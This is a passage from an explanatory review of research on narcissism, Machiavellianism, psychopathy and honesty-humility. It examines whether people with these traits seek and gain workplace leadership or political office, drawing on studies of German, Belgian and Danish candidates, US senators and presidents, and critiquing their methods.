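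It is less clear whether familiarity turns narcissists' advantage into a handicap. In Ong's teams the advantage only disappeared, but Schyns and colleagues describe peers whose opinion of narcissists eventually became negative. The difference matters for a career because, if colleagues only stop being impressed, a narcissist who has already won a promotion can keep it and compete for the next one on equal terms.

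Even long acquaintance may not reveal much about a colleague's personality. De Vries reports that people's ratings of their own personality at work correlate at no more than about 0.30 with other people's ratings of them. Some of that disagreement comes from people who don't know themselves well, but the correlation is low enough that an employee could be much more selfish than colleagues realise.

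### Winning support

Leaders also need supporters, and followers differ in whom they prefer. One theory is that people with dark traits appeal to those who feel self-uncertainty, meaning doubt about who they are and where they belong. After a merger, for example, an employee whose profession and team have disappeared might welcome a boss who seems to have no doubts.

*Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports two surveys, of 58 and 87 people, and an experiment with 189. People who felt uncertain about themselves gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits than others did. Some of the leaders were real and others hypothetical.

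That compares followers with one another, so it does not show that uncertain people preferred a psychopathic leader to a decent one. They may want any leader more than confident people do. In an election or a promotion round, uncertainty helps a ruthless candidate only if uncertain people prefer that candidate to the alternatives.

The surveys were also small. If the true correlation were 0.2, a survey of 58 people would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. When a small study does reach significance, its estimate of the effect tends to be too large.

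Three further experiments, with 141, 238 and 602 people, studied would-be leaders. When people high in the dark triad felt uncertain about themselves, they became more hostile to others, and this hostility increased their motivation to lead. A period of upheaval could therefore bring forward more ruthless candidates and make some followers more willing to accept them, though the experiments tested the two halves of this prediction separately.

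Other research suggests that most people want something different from a leader. In four studies with 1,151 people from Western countries, *On the Road to Power* found that people willingly gave power to someone who showed both benevolence and integrity. They did not willingly give it to a kind person who broke rules or an upright person who seemed indifferent to others.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because people can only judge the benevolence and integrity they see, and a skilled manipulator might display both for an hour. One statement in the standard Machiavellianism questionnaire is "It is wise to flatter important people", and someone who acts on it may well seem benevolent to the people who decide on promotions. But the studies of power granting did not test whether Machiavellians can fool people in this way.

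### Where the traits should help most

If narcissists impress people at first and disappoint them later, they should do best where the people choosing leaders have only brief contact with the candidates. They should also benefit from changing employers often, because they can make a new first impression each time. And they should do better where results are hard to check, since a poor record would then do less to correct that impression. A consultant who changes firms every two years and works on projects that take five years to succeed or fail would meet all these conditions.

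Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissism correlated with ratings at 0.18 among new acquaintances and 0.09 among longer ones. At those correlations, someone in the more narcissistic half has about a 56% chance of an above-average rating from new acquaintances and about a 53% chance from longer ones. To estimate roughly how much brief contact could matter over a career, suppose there are three promotion rounds, half the candidates pass each round, and only these ratings matter.

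| Who judges the candidates | More narcissistic half who pass all three rounds | Less narcissistic half who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New acquaintances each time | 17% | 9% | 2.0 |
| People who know them | 15% | 10% | 1.4 |

Real careers seem closer to the second row. Among the Flemish graduates, narcissistic tendencies correlated at 0.10 with managerial level 15 years later. If narcissism and managerial level both followed a bell curve, the more narcissistic half would be about 1.3 times as likely to reach the top eighth as the less narcissistic half. The calculation also leaves out poor performance and the enemies a narcissist might make between promotions.

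Of the three conditions, only brief contact has direct support, and only for narcissism. That support comes from Ong's study of student teams and Grijalva and colleagues' comparison between studies, both of which measured opinions about people, not promotions.

Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable graduates who had changed employers more often did not gain significantly more power than those who had moved less. This is the closest thing to a direct test, in real careers, of whether ruthless employees can escape a bad reputation by changing jobs, and it counts against that idea. However, the test concerned disagreeableness, which makes a worse first impression than narcissism does, and it could have missed a modest effect.

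Unclear results may protect people with these traits, but this is mostly inference. O'Boyle and colleagues describe research in which Machiavellians did better in loosely organised workplaces, where it is presumably harder to trace who did what. However, the hedge fund managers with psychopathic tendencies had their jobs despite earning lower returns, in an industry that constantly measures results. Clear results may do little to remove such people if employers or investors are slow to act.

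A company could test much of this with its own records by measuring narcissism when people apply. It could then compare how strongly the trait predicts success among outsiders, whom interviewers barely know, and among internal candidates, whose managers have worked with them for years. If brief contact helps narcissists, the trait should predict external hiring better than internal promotion, and the gap should be widest in jobs without clear targets.

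## Are the people who seek political office less honest and humble than others?

People who describe themselves as less honest and humble are more likely to have thought about running for political office and feel better qualified for it. Whether they are also more likely to run is less certain. In the largest survey they were more likely to run, but careless or boastful answers could have produced much of that result. Candidates for the Danish parliament, by contrast, describe themselves as more honest and humble than ordinary citizens do.

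Political scientists call early interest in running for office "nascent ambition." They usually measure it by asking whether a person has ever thought about running and how qualified the person feels. Someone who sits through a bad council meeting and thinks "I could do better than that" has some nascent ambition, even if they never run.

### North American studies of ambition

The early studies relied heavily on students. According to Peterson and Palmer's *The Dark is Rising* (2021), Blais and Pruysers found in 2017 that people higher in Machiavellianism or narcissism felt more qualified for a political career and expected more success in one. Blais, Pruysers and Chen followed up in 2019 with a sample of Canadian citizens. According to van de Wardt et al., that study found higher ambition among people low in honesty-humility and among those high in psychopathy.

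The traits may also attract people to different parts of the job. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that Machiavellians were more ambitious, more likely to enjoy the tasks of campaigning and more likely to expect to do well as candidates. Narcissists had thought about running and felt qualified, but they were less interested in campaign work. A narcissist may like the idea of being a senator but not want to spend months phoning donors. Peterson acknowledged in a Susquehanna University news item that these data also came from students.

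Peterson and Palmer (2021) paid 804 adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to fill in the Dirty Dozen and answer questions about politics. All three dark traits predicted having thought about running for office and feeling qualified, although the link between narcissism and feeling qualified narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The chance of having thought about running "many times" was about 60 percentage points higher at the top of the combined dark triad scale than at the bottom.

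That effect is enormous, and there are reasons to distrust it. In the five-country survey described below, only about 2% of people had thought many times about running for office. The three traits were also almost indistinguishable in the Mechanical Turk sample. Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.89, or 0.96 after correction for unreliable measurement. O'Boyle and colleagues had found a corrected average of 0.59 across many studies. When traits overlap this much, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

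One possible cause of the link between dark traits and interest in running for office is that some participants agreed with everything. Agreeing with any of the twelve Dirty Dozen statements raises a dark trait score, so someone who agrees with them all looks manipulative, vain and callous. The same person may also claim to have thought about running for office. Participants with high dark trait scores also reported more charitable activity, which fits a habit of saying yes better than it fits callousness.

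A tendency to agree with every statement does not explain all the answers, though. The survey also measured the "light triad", three benevolent traits such as faith in humanity. People who agreed with everything would have scored high on both triads, but the two sets of traits were almost unrelated. Careless participants who agreed with everything could still have cancelled out a negative relationship among careful ones, but the published correlations do not show whether this happened.

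The results of a 2022 US survey, reported in *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023), are also ambiguous. The 14% of respondents who said they knowingly shared misinformation were more likely than others to want to run for office and to support political violence. They may be unscrupulous people with political ambitions, or some of them may have agreed with survey items regardless of content.

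### A survey in five countries

Van de Wardt et al. examined whether the Canadian result held in other political systems. North American voters mostly choose between individual candidates in a district, which might attract self-promoters more than a system in which people vote for a party's list. The researchers used online surveys from early 2022 of 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Respondents reported their political ambition, whether anyone had ever asked them to run, and whether they had ever run, at any level.

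The questionnaire had four statements for each of the six HEXACO traits, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The survey's codebook, POLEVPOP (2023), lists the four for honesty-humility:

- "I find it difficult to lie"
- a statement about wanting to learn dishonest ways of getting rich
- "I want to be famous"
- "I am entitled to special treatment"

Agreeing with the statement about lying raises a person's score, and agreeing with any of the others lowers it.

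The next table gives the results, with the other five traits, age, income, education, political interest and several other characteristics held constant. The middle half of the sample scored between 4.5 and 6 on honesty-humility, and the third column shows how much the chance of each outcome changes between those two scores. The last column shows the gap between women and men for comparison.

| Outcome | Chance at the lowest and highest honesty-humility | Change across the middle half | Women compared with men |
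|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought about running | 38% and 13% | -6 points | -7 points |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% and 29% | -9 points | -13 points |
| Had been asked to run | 14% and 6% | -2 points | -3 points |
| Had run | 21% and 2% | -3 points | -2 points |

Among fairly typical people, honesty-humility matters about as much as sex does, and political scientists regard the gap between men and women as important. Few people ever run for office, so the three-point change for having run is proportionally large. On the researchers' fitted curve, someone who scored 4.5 had about a 6% chance of having run, and someone who scored 6 had about a 3% chance.

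The figures for the lowest possible score are more dramatic but less informative, because the 21% is mostly an extrapolation. To score 1, a person has to completely reject the statement about lying and completely agree with the other three. If scores followed a bell curve with this sample's average and spread, only about one of the 11,610 respondents would score that low.

In all five countries, people lower in honesty-humility were significantly more likely to have thought about running for office and to have run. They also felt significantly more qualified in every country except the Netherlands, where the estimate was about the same size as elsewhere but not significant. The estimates for being asked to run were all in the same direction, but most were not significant until the researchers switched to a method designed for rare events, which made four of the five significant.

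Four statements are very few for measuring a trait, and van de Wardt et al. acknowledge that people's answers to them were not very consistent. Such inconsistency usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The measure of feeling qualified, however, partly overlaps with honesty-humility, which includes modesty. A person who feels entitled to special treatment will probably also feel entitled to a seat on the council. This overlap can make the relationship look stronger than it is.

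### What "being asked" means

According to the POLEVPOP codebook, only people who said they had never run for office received the survey's two questions about ambition and its question about whether anyone had asked them to run. This is why 773 people in the data said they had run but only 599 said they had been asked, even though parties ask many of their candidates to stand.

Van de Wardt et al. conclude that their figures understate how much more often people low in honesty-humility receive such requests, because the figures exclude people who ran, many of whom had presumably received one. That is likely if the candidates in the sample were less honest and humble. But the exclusion also changes what the question measures, because the 599 people who were asked never ran. Most of them probably said no, and they may differ from the people who said yes.

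The survey also did not record who had asked people to run. A party official who approaches a respected head teacher and a friend who says "you should run" over a drink would both count. So the result does not show that parties prefer dishonest people. Van de Wardt et al. say they cannot separate recruiters' preferences from self-promotion. Someone who often talks about their own talent for leadership will get more encouragement than someone who doesn't, whatever the party is looking for.

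A party recruiter might see insincerity and self-confidence as useful in a campaign, or might avoid people with these traits because they cause scandals. The survey has no information on what recruiters thought.

### Could careless or boastful answers explain the result?

The participants came from a commercial panel whose members sign up and earn points for completing surveys. The researchers set quotas for age, sex and education and weighted the results to match each country's electorate. These steps correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for people who answer without reading the questions.

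The survey team did look for such people. According to the POLEVPOP codebook, 15,094 people in the five countries started the survey. The team removed 1,819 who gave the same answer to a whole block of policy questions, 530 who finished in less than a third of the average time, and 413 for fraudulent responses, such as duplicate entries and comments that no human seemed to have written. In all, it removed 18% of those who started.

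Those checks are reasonable, but they miss a lot. Earlier work by the Pew Research Center found that 76% of bogus respondents, meaning people who make no effort to answer truthfully, passed both a speed check and an attention check. In a more recent test of 11,114 American adults, described in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave at least one such impossible answer. In the same test, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in earlier surveys that recruited people at random.

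These rates come from a different survey, conducted in one country more than two years later, so they can't be applied directly to the five-country data. But even a much lower rate would matter, because careless answers tend to lower the honesty-humility score. Someone who completely agrees with all four statements scores (7 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and someone who answers at random scores 4 on average. The sample's average was 5.1, and only a quarter of people scored below 4.5, so careless respondents mostly end up among the "dishonest".

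Suppose that 1,000 people take the survey and 50 of them answer carelessly. Of the 950 careful people, 4% have run for office, regardless of how honest they are. Half of the careless people say that they have run, and all of them score in the bottom quarter on honesty-humility. In that quarter, 33 of 250 people, or 13%, then say that they have run, compared with 4% of everyone else. Overall, 6.3% of the sample claims to have run, close to the real survey's 6.7%. A small number of careless people could therefore make low honesty-humility appear strongly related to running for office when the two are unrelated.

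Two other results fit this explanation. Van de Wardt et al. found that the relationship between honesty-humility and having run for office was steep at very low honesty-humility scores and flattened out at higher ones, as it would if careless respondents were concentrated at the lowest scores. They also found that people who had run were less extraverted and less conscientious than others. Extraverts are more likely to become leaders almost everywhere else, and it is hard to see why they would avoid elections. Van de Wardt et al. suggest that extraversion matters less for minor offices with little publicity, but that would explain why there was no positive link, not why the link was negative. Careless answers would explain the negative link, because random clicking and constant agreement both give an extraversion score of about 4, and the average was 5.

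Careless answering does not explain everything. People who had run for office also scored slightly higher on agreeableness, though this difference was significant only on a looser test, and careless answers would not obviously produce it. The survey team had already removed the most blatant careless responses, and nobody knows how many others remained.

Better checks for careless answers would not catch boasting. The survey took people's word that they had run for office, and people who do not find it difficult to lie and who want to be famous seem more likely than others to invent a candidacy or to count an election for class president. In that case, the low scores for honesty and humility would be accurate, but they would predict claiming to have run, not necessarily running.

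Van de Wardt et al. considered whether people made themselves look more honest than they are. They found little sign of it, because the scores were roughly bell-shaped and averaged only slightly higher than those for extraversion. They also cite evidence that people answer such questions truthfully when they are anonymous. This evidence only concerns people exaggerating their virtues, so it does not rule out careless answers or false claims of having run for office.

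The findings on ambition are more reliable. The survey skipped the questions on ambition for anyone who said they had run, which would have excluded most people who agree with everything. Boasting is also a less likely explanation, because having once thought about running is not very impressive. Random clickers would still affect the results, but a real link is more believable here because the Canadian study and the VU Amsterdam research on career ambition, described in the previous section, also found one.

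Researchers could check much of this with the existing data. The questionnaire contains statements that nearly contradict each other, such as "I work precisely" and "I often do things without really thinking". If the link between personality and having run for office disappeared once they removed everyone who strongly agreed with both, it would probably be an artefact. To detect boastful false claims of having run, a new survey could ask for the year and place of the candidacy and check them against election records.

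### Danish candidates who call themselves honest

In *House of Cards or West Wing?*, Schumacher and Zettler (2019) gave a HEXACO questionnaire to 239 candidates for the Danish national parliament and compared their answers with those of a community sample. The candidates rated themselves much higher on honesty-humility than ordinary citizens did. More experienced candidates, women and those further to the right rated themselves highest.

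The later five-country survey also included Denmark, and Danes who said they had run for office were lower in honesty-humility than other Danes. So differences between countries cannot explain the conflicting results.

An obvious explanation is that the candidates described themselves flatteringly. They could be hurt if an answer such as "I want to be famous" got out, and they have practice in presenting themselves well. Van de Wardt et al. favour this explanation, arguing that surveys of politicians are prone to flattering answers while anonymous surveys of citizens are not. The rest of the Danish results support it. The candidates also rated themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience than citizens did, and as less emotional, all of which sound better in a politician.

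Some of those differences are probably real, since shy people seldom run for parliament. But we can't tell from the self-ratings how much of the gap in honesty-humility comes from candidates flattering themselves. The problem is worse for this trait than for the others, because a dishonest candidate who lies about it will score as honest.

Van de Wardt et al. suggest party screening as an alternative. People low in honesty-humility might seek local office more often but then fail to advance, because party members who have worked with them refuse to nominate them for higher office. Parties have a reason to screen out such people, since other research finds that voters want politicians who are more honest and humble than the voters themselves.

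However, the screening would have to be strict, because in the five-country figures a person who scored 4.5 was about twice as likely to have run as a person who scored 6. For national candidates to be more honest than citizens, parties would have to be more than twice as likely to advance the higher scorer. That could happen over several rounds of selection. Strict screening would also fit the finding that more experienced Danish candidates rated themselves higher, although experience may simply make politicians better at giving answers that reflect well on them.

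Different offices could also attract or keep different people for reasons other than screening. The five-country survey did not ask which office people had run for. Those who said they had run were less educated than the members of their national parliaments, so van de Wardt et al. think most had stood for a lower office, such as a local council seat. A local race may appeal to someone who wants a planning decision to go their way, while a national career requires years of unpaid party work first.

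The two studies differ on other traits as well as honesty. Danish parliamentary candidates were more extraverted and conscientious than citizens, while past candidates in the five-country survey were less so. Screening could produce all three differences if parties promoted outgoing, hard-working and honest people. But the same differences would appear without screening if Danish candidates flattered themselves in their answers and some people in the larger survey answered carelessly.

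Neither study is therefore good evidence about the honesty of people who run for office. A better study would take candidates' names from the ballot and ask people who know them well to rate them anonymously. It would also need the same ratings for similar people who had never run, because friends tend to rate everyone generously.

A prospective study would be better still, because people in the five-country survey answered the personality questions after they had run for office, and campaigning might itself make people more comfortable with insincerity. Van de Wardt et al. think this is unlikely to explain much, because personality is very stable after about the age of 30 and most candidates are older than that. They recommend following politically ambitious people over time.

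### Narcissism and empathy among those who run

In studies of Americans cited by van de Wardt et al., Sendinc and Hatemi (2023) found that people higher in grandiose narcissism were more likely to run for office. Clifford, Kirkland and Simas (2019) found that people higher in empathy were more likely to have political ambitions and to run.

The findings are compatible. One candidate may run because she wants to see her name on posters, another because she is upset about the closure of a care home, and a third for both reasons. Each study concentrated on a single trait, so the studies do not show whether the same people were both narcissistic and empathic. People who think highly of themselves may also overrate their own empathy, which would make candidates look more empathic than they are.

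The five-country results are similarly mixed. People who had run, been asked to run or thought about running tended to be lower in honesty-humility, and were more willing to say that they wanted fame or special treatment. But they also tended to be slightly more agreeable. In the HEXACO model, agreeableness is largely about staying calm and not holding grudges. That is not the same as empathy, but it still suggests that these people are not ruthless in every respect.

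There is also some evidence on narcissism from better samples, though it concerns political activity in general rather than running for office. *Psychology study indicates that narcissists are more involved in politics* (Dolan, 2020) describes research by Fazekas and Hatemi that included nationally representative surveys of 500 Americans and 2,450 Danes, along with a web survey of 2,280 Americans. More narcissistic people were more likely to contact politicians, sign petitions and donate money, even among people equally interested in politics. They were no more likely to vote in general elections.

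The parts of narcissism had different effects. People who felt superior to others and entitled to authority over them took part in politics more, while those who felt self-sufficient took part less. Feeling superior is close to the low end of honesty-humility, so this result agrees with the findings on ambition. It also suggests that a total narcissism score will understate the link with politics, because it combines parts with opposite effects.

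## Do candidates with dark traits win elections and gain influence?

Dark traits seem to make little difference to who wins elections. In a large German survey, candidates who won seats scored slightly lower on dark traits than those who lost. Among leading national candidates, narcissism and Machiavellianism had no clear link with votes, while psychopathy may have been linked with more votes.

The evidence on politicians already in office is mixed. Disagreeable members of Belgian parliaments have done somewhat better than agreeable ones, but US senators who came across as psychopathic did not gain influence from holding leadership positions. Historians rate bold US presidents more highly, though boldness is not what people usually mean by ruthlessness.

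There is little research on dark traits in real politicians. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found only 40 English-language studies since 2002, half of them about the United States. Four in five relied at least partly on outside raters, such as historians or voters, and fewer than one in five involved the politicians themselves.

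### Winners and losers in German state elections

For *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (2022), Maier, Dian and Oschatz contacted 3,842 candidates in six German state elections held in 2021 and 2022, and 1,632 gave usable answers. The candidates rated their agreement with six statements, including "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it", from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (fully agree). The researchers kept the questionnaire short and fairly inoffensive so that politicians would finish it.

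The average score was 2.50. Candidates who won seats scored 0.127 points lower than those who lost (95% interval -0.24 to -0.01), with sex, age, incumbency, left-right position and extremism held constant. The gap is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Candidates who had sat in parliament before the election did not differ significantly from the others (0.06, interval -0.11 to 0.22).

The gap between winners and losers shrank almost to zero (-0.025) when the researchers also held the six HEXACO traits constant. The original gap can still be real, because comparing candidates who are equally honest and agreeable removes much of what the dark score measures. The score correlated at -0.42 with honesty-humility and at -0.38 with agreeableness.

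A better reason for caution is that about 38% of the participants stood for small parties without seats in parliament, and most of them had little chance of winning whatever their personality. The comparison did not hold party constant, so it may partly reflect what kind of person joins a small party. The survey also began the day after each election, and people who have just lost may be more willing to say that they want their rivals to fail.

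These results are therefore only weak evidence that voters or parties reject ruthless candidates. They do count against a large advantage for such candidates, which would have led to clearly higher scores among the winners.

Maier and colleagues also report that the candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than a sample of German students, and conclude that politicians have clearly darker personalities than citizens. But the students had answered different questionnaires, and using the same 1 to 5 scale does not make the scores comparable. For example, the politicians were asked whether they agreed that "There are things you should hide from other people to preserve your reputation". A kind and honest politician might well agree with that after a bad newspaper interview.

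### Leading candidates around the world

Presidents and party leaders rarely fill in personality questionnaires, so *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) used ratings by academics instead. It covered 122 leading candidates, including Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron, in 55 national elections between June 2016 and March 2018. An average of six experts on the country's politics rated each candidate, using two statements per trait.

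The table gives the average ratings and the link between each trait and the candidate's vote share. The last column shows the change in vote share, in percentage points, for each extra point on the trait, holding constant the candidate's other traits, incumbency, campaign style and several features of the election. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Trait | Average rating (0 to 4) | Change in vote share per point (95% interval) |
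|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 2.70 | -2.0 (-7.0 to 3.1) |
| Psychopathy | 2.12 | 4.2 (-0.6 to 8.9) |
| Machiavellianism | 2.13 | 0.8 (-4.3 to 6.0) |
| Agreeableness | 1.82 | -0.7 (-5.7 to 4.3) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.68 | 5.7 (1.2 to 10.1) |
| Extraversion | 2.27 | -4.6 (-8.3 to -0.8) |

Experts saw the typical leading candidate as quite narcissistic, but the more narcissistic candidates did not get more votes. Conscientious candidates did better, and extraverted ones did worse. This is surprising, because extraverts have an advantage in most other studies of leadership. Nai suggests that voters may see extraversion as a lack of seriousness.

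The psychopathy result most favours the popular belief, but it is shaky. It misses the usual threshold for significance, and it weakened when Nai measured electoral success in other ways or adjusted for the country's region and economy. In his discussion, Nai puts the gain at about 6 percentage points for each point of psychopathy, but the coefficient in his main results is 4.2.

The 4.2-point gain also applies to an unusual candidate, one who is more callous than others but just as conscientious and open to new experiences. In this sample, psychopathy correlated at -0.49 with conscientiousness and at -0.44 with openness, and both of those traits were associated with more votes. If the other seven traits change along with psychopathy as they usually did among these candidates, the gain shrinks to roughly 1.3 points, so the typical callous candidate gets little or no benefit from being callous.

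On the other hand, holding campaign style constant may hide part of the advantage of psychopathy. Candidates who appealed more to voters' fears got more votes, about 3.9 points for each point on a ten-point scale. If callous candidates are more willing to frighten voters, some of their gain would be attributed to fear appeals rather than to psychopathy. But appeals to enthusiasm worked equally well, so candidates unwilling to frighten voters have an alternative.

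Narcissism may help some candidates and hurt others. In Nai's estimates, it was associated with more votes for right-wing candidates and fewer for left-wing ones, with the switch slightly to the right of centre. But he tested 40 such combinations of a personality trait and a candidate's background. Four, including this one, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about two would be expected to pass by chance.

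Even if the ratings are fair, they cannot show how candidates got onto the ballot. The sample includes only the two or three leading contenders in each race for national office, all of whom had already won over a party or movement.

The experts rated politicians higher on the dark traits than the state candidates in the German survey rated themselves. The experts' average across the three traits was about 2.3, or 3.3 when converted to a scale from 1 to 5, while the candidates' average was 2.5. The gap could mean that people with darker traits rise to national leadership, but it could equally mean that experts judge politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves.

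### Popular with some voters, disliked by others

An average effect on votes can hide strong feelings in both directions. Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2025) write in *Ripping the public apart?* that the public generally dislikes politicians with dark personalities, but that more aggressive voters rather like them. They also cite evidence that voters with populist attitudes, who tend to distrust elites, particularly like such candidates.

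Their own study examined hostility between political camps. They combined expert ratings of 91 leading candidates in 40 elections with surveys of about 34,000 voters, who had rated their country's party leaders from 0 (strong dislike) to 10 (strong liking). For each voter, they calculated the gap between the rating of the voter's own party leader and the average rating of the other leaders, giving larger parties more weight. A voter who gives her own leader 9 and the leaders of two equally large rival parties 3 and 5 has a gap of 5.

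Supporters of darker candidates did not have larger gaps overall, but among supporters whose left-right position was very close to the candidate's, the gap was larger when the candidate was darker. This was clearest for Machiavellianism. The personality of the leader voters disliked most had little to do with the size of the gap, so voters' hostility was more closely related to their own leader's dark traits than to the disliked leader's.

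The result held when Nai and colleagues accounted for how negative the candidates' campaigns were and for the experts' own political leanings. They point out that they still cannot tell whether ruthless leaders teach followers to despise the other side or people who already despise it choose ruthless leaders.

Electoral rules affect the chances of a candidate who is loved by a few and disliked by many. Suppose 35% of voters adore a ruthless candidate and the other 65% would vote for almost anyone else. In a race against three opponents who split the remaining votes evenly, the candidate wins with 35% against about 22% each. In a run-off between the top two, the same candidate loses heavily. A primary election, in which only a party's keenest supporters take part, could also favour such a person. This may be one reason why studies that mix many kinds of election find little effect on average,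 though Nai found that the relationship between personality and votes did not differ between presidential and parliamentary elections.

### Disagreeable politicians in Belgium

The best evidence that unpleasantness helps in politics comes from Belgium. *Nice guys finish last* (Joly, Soroka and Loewen, 2018) analysed the self-ratings of 232 members of the federal and regional parliaments, collected in 2015 at the end of long personal interviews. The politicians rated how well each item described them on a scale from 1 to 7. Each Big Five trait had only two items, which for agreeableness were "critical, quarrelsome" and "sympathetic, warm".

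Belgian voters can support individual candidates on a party's list, which makes it possible to compare members of the same party. Politicians one point lower in agreeableness did better on three measures:

- They received a share of their party's local vote that was 1.5 percentage points larger (95% interval -0.1 to 3.1), compared with an average share of 12%.
- They had been in parliament for 1.1 years longer (0.1 to 2.0), compared with an average of 7.4 years.
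- They had about 40% higher odds of having held a top position, such as minister or party leader. For a politician with an average chance of 23%, that would mean a chance of about 30%.

These differences are large enough to matter in a career, but only the second was statistically significant. The third shrank to about 28% higher odds once the researchers held sex and education constant, and was no longer close to significant. Sex matters because men were more likely to have held top positions.

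The result for years in parliament has other possible explanations. A third of the politicians had entered parliament in the year before the interviews, and parties may have begun to recruit warmer people. Years of parliamentary debate may also make people more critical, or at least more willing to describe themselves that way. The politicians took the personality test after the votes, the years in office and the promotions, so their scores can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

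Joly and colleagues suggest that party leaders may see agreeable colleagues as docile, and that voters may reward politicians who do not give way. They find the result notable because Belgium's governments are coalitions, where being able to compromise ought to help politicians.

The Belgian study included no losing candidates, so it does not really conflict with the German survey, in which winners had slightly lower dark scores. Disagreeableness might make people less likely to be elected but help those who are, for example because they bargain harder for good jobs. A politician can also be critical and quarrelsome without being dishonest. Someone who spends ten years fighting her own party over a polluted river would probably score low on agreeableness.

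### Gaining support in the US Senate

Politicians need their colleagues' support, as well as votes and titles, to get anything done. Leanne ten Brinke, who led the hedge fund study described earlier, and her colleagues examined this in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016). They judged the personalities of 151 senators from speeches on the Senate floor between 1989 and 1998.

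The team collected 502 video clips, one for each senator in each two-year Congress. Trained coders watched the first minute of each clip, when senators typically introduce a bill or an issue in a standard way. According to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*, the coders counted friendly expressions, talk of compromise and modest dress as signs of virtue. They counted a lack of emotional expression, an expansive posture and frequent use of "I" as signs of vice.

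The researchers measured a senator's influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored, or put their names to, the senator's bills. Senators with more co-sponsors also got more bills passed. The researchers then compared how many co-sponsors each senator had before and after taking a leading role on a committee.

Before senators took on leadership roles, neither virtue nor vice was related to their number of co-sponsors, according to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*. Afterwards, the most virtuous senators gained an average of about one co-sponsor per bill. Senators who showed signs of vice gained none, and those who seemed psychopathic may have lost support.

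Pacific Standard also suggests that more Machiavellian senators may have power early in their careers, but it reports no link between Machiavellianism and power at that stage. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that scheming helps people get ahead at first but hurts them later.

The study's strength is that it compares senators with their earlier selves, which removes lasting differences such as the size of their state. Its weakness is that it judges character from one minute of a formal speech. A manipulative senator has good reason to smile and talk about compromise, and would then be rated virtuous. The study therefore shows most directly that senators who *look* cooperative get more cooperation once they chair a committee. That fits the studies of power granting described earlier, in which people gave power to those who showed benevolence and integrity.

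### Bold presidents and narcissistic presidents

The research on US presidents mentioned earlier is the most famous in this area. Its main positive finding is about boldness, and researchers dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy, yet people often cite the research as proof that psychopathic traits help in politics.

For *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012), 121 biographers, journalists and scholars rated the personalities of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. They filled in a long Big Five questionnaire describing each president as he was in the five years before he took office. The researchers estimated the parts of psychopathy from these answers, using formulas from earlier studies, rather than asking the experts to rate it directly.

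They estimated the presidents' boldness and impulsive antisociality, the two main parts of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. They also estimated scores on the two halves of Hare's checklist, which cover a cold, manipulative character and an impulsive, antisocial way of life. The table compares the presidents with ordinary people whose acquaintances had rated them on the same questionnaire, and shows which parts were associated with historians' ratings and attempts at impeachment.

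| Part of psychopathy | Presidents' average compared with ordinary people's (standard deviations) | Link with rated overall performance | Link with impeachment resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | +0.42 | Better | None found |
| Impulsive antisociality | +0.06 | None found | More likely |
| Cold and manipulative character | +0.74 | None found | More likely |
| Impulsive and antisocial way of life | +0.13 | None found | More likely |

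The performance ratings came from separate polls of historians. In a 2009 poll of 62 historians by the television network C-SPAN, boldness accounted for 3.6% of the variation in overall ratings, 4.4% in ratings for handling crises and 6.4% in ratings for persuading the public. These percentages are rough, and the true shares may be larger, because the researchers divided a test statistic by the 177 personality ratings although there were only 42 presidents.

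Leaving out the few historians who had rated both personality and performance changed the results little. The results were less clear when other traits were held constant. Among equally extraverted presidents, boldness was no longer significantly linked to C-SPAN ratings of overall performance or crisis management, although bolder presidents still had higher combined scores from 12 other polls. Boldness includes social confidence, so comparing equally extraverted presidents also removes part of boldness itself.

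Theodore Roosevelt had the highest boldness score, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt, while William Howard Taft had the lowest. Abraham Lincoln ranked 24th of the 42 presidents, so a president can evidently be revered without being especially bold.

The findings for elections are weaker. Boldness had no significant link with re-election, and its link with landslide victories (at least 55% of the popular vote) fell short of significance. Colder and more manipulative presidents were more likely to have won by a landslide, but no more likely to win re-election. The landslide result is the only sign of an electoral advantage for the ruthless side of psychopathy, and it comes from one of 32 tests of presidents' records.

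Lilienfeld and colleagues also estimated presidents' coldheartedness separately and found that it was not associated with better ratings in the main polls. The two significant associations they report were both negative, one with presidents' pursuit of equal justice and the other with their ability to compromise.

Ashley Watts and colleagues applied the same approach to narcissism in a 2013 study. Nai reports that grandiose narcissism was associated with persuasiveness, some ratings of greatness and electoral success, but also with unethical behaviour and impeachment resolutions. Watts and colleagues called it a "double-edged sword". Narcissism combines confidence with entitlement, which may explain why it was linked to both success and misconduct.

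These studies cover only people who reached the office. They also rely on experts who know how each presidency turned out, and success may make a president look bolder in hindsight. The researchers argue that hindsight cannot explain everything, partly because the experts did not know that anyone would use their answers to estimate boldness.

### Why a trait can be common among leaders without helping candidates

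In the presidential study, presidents differed most from ordinary people on the part of psychopathy that describes a cold and manipulative character. If scores follow a bell curve, the average president scored higher on it than about 77% of ordinary people. For several reasons, this difference does not show that coldness helps people become president.

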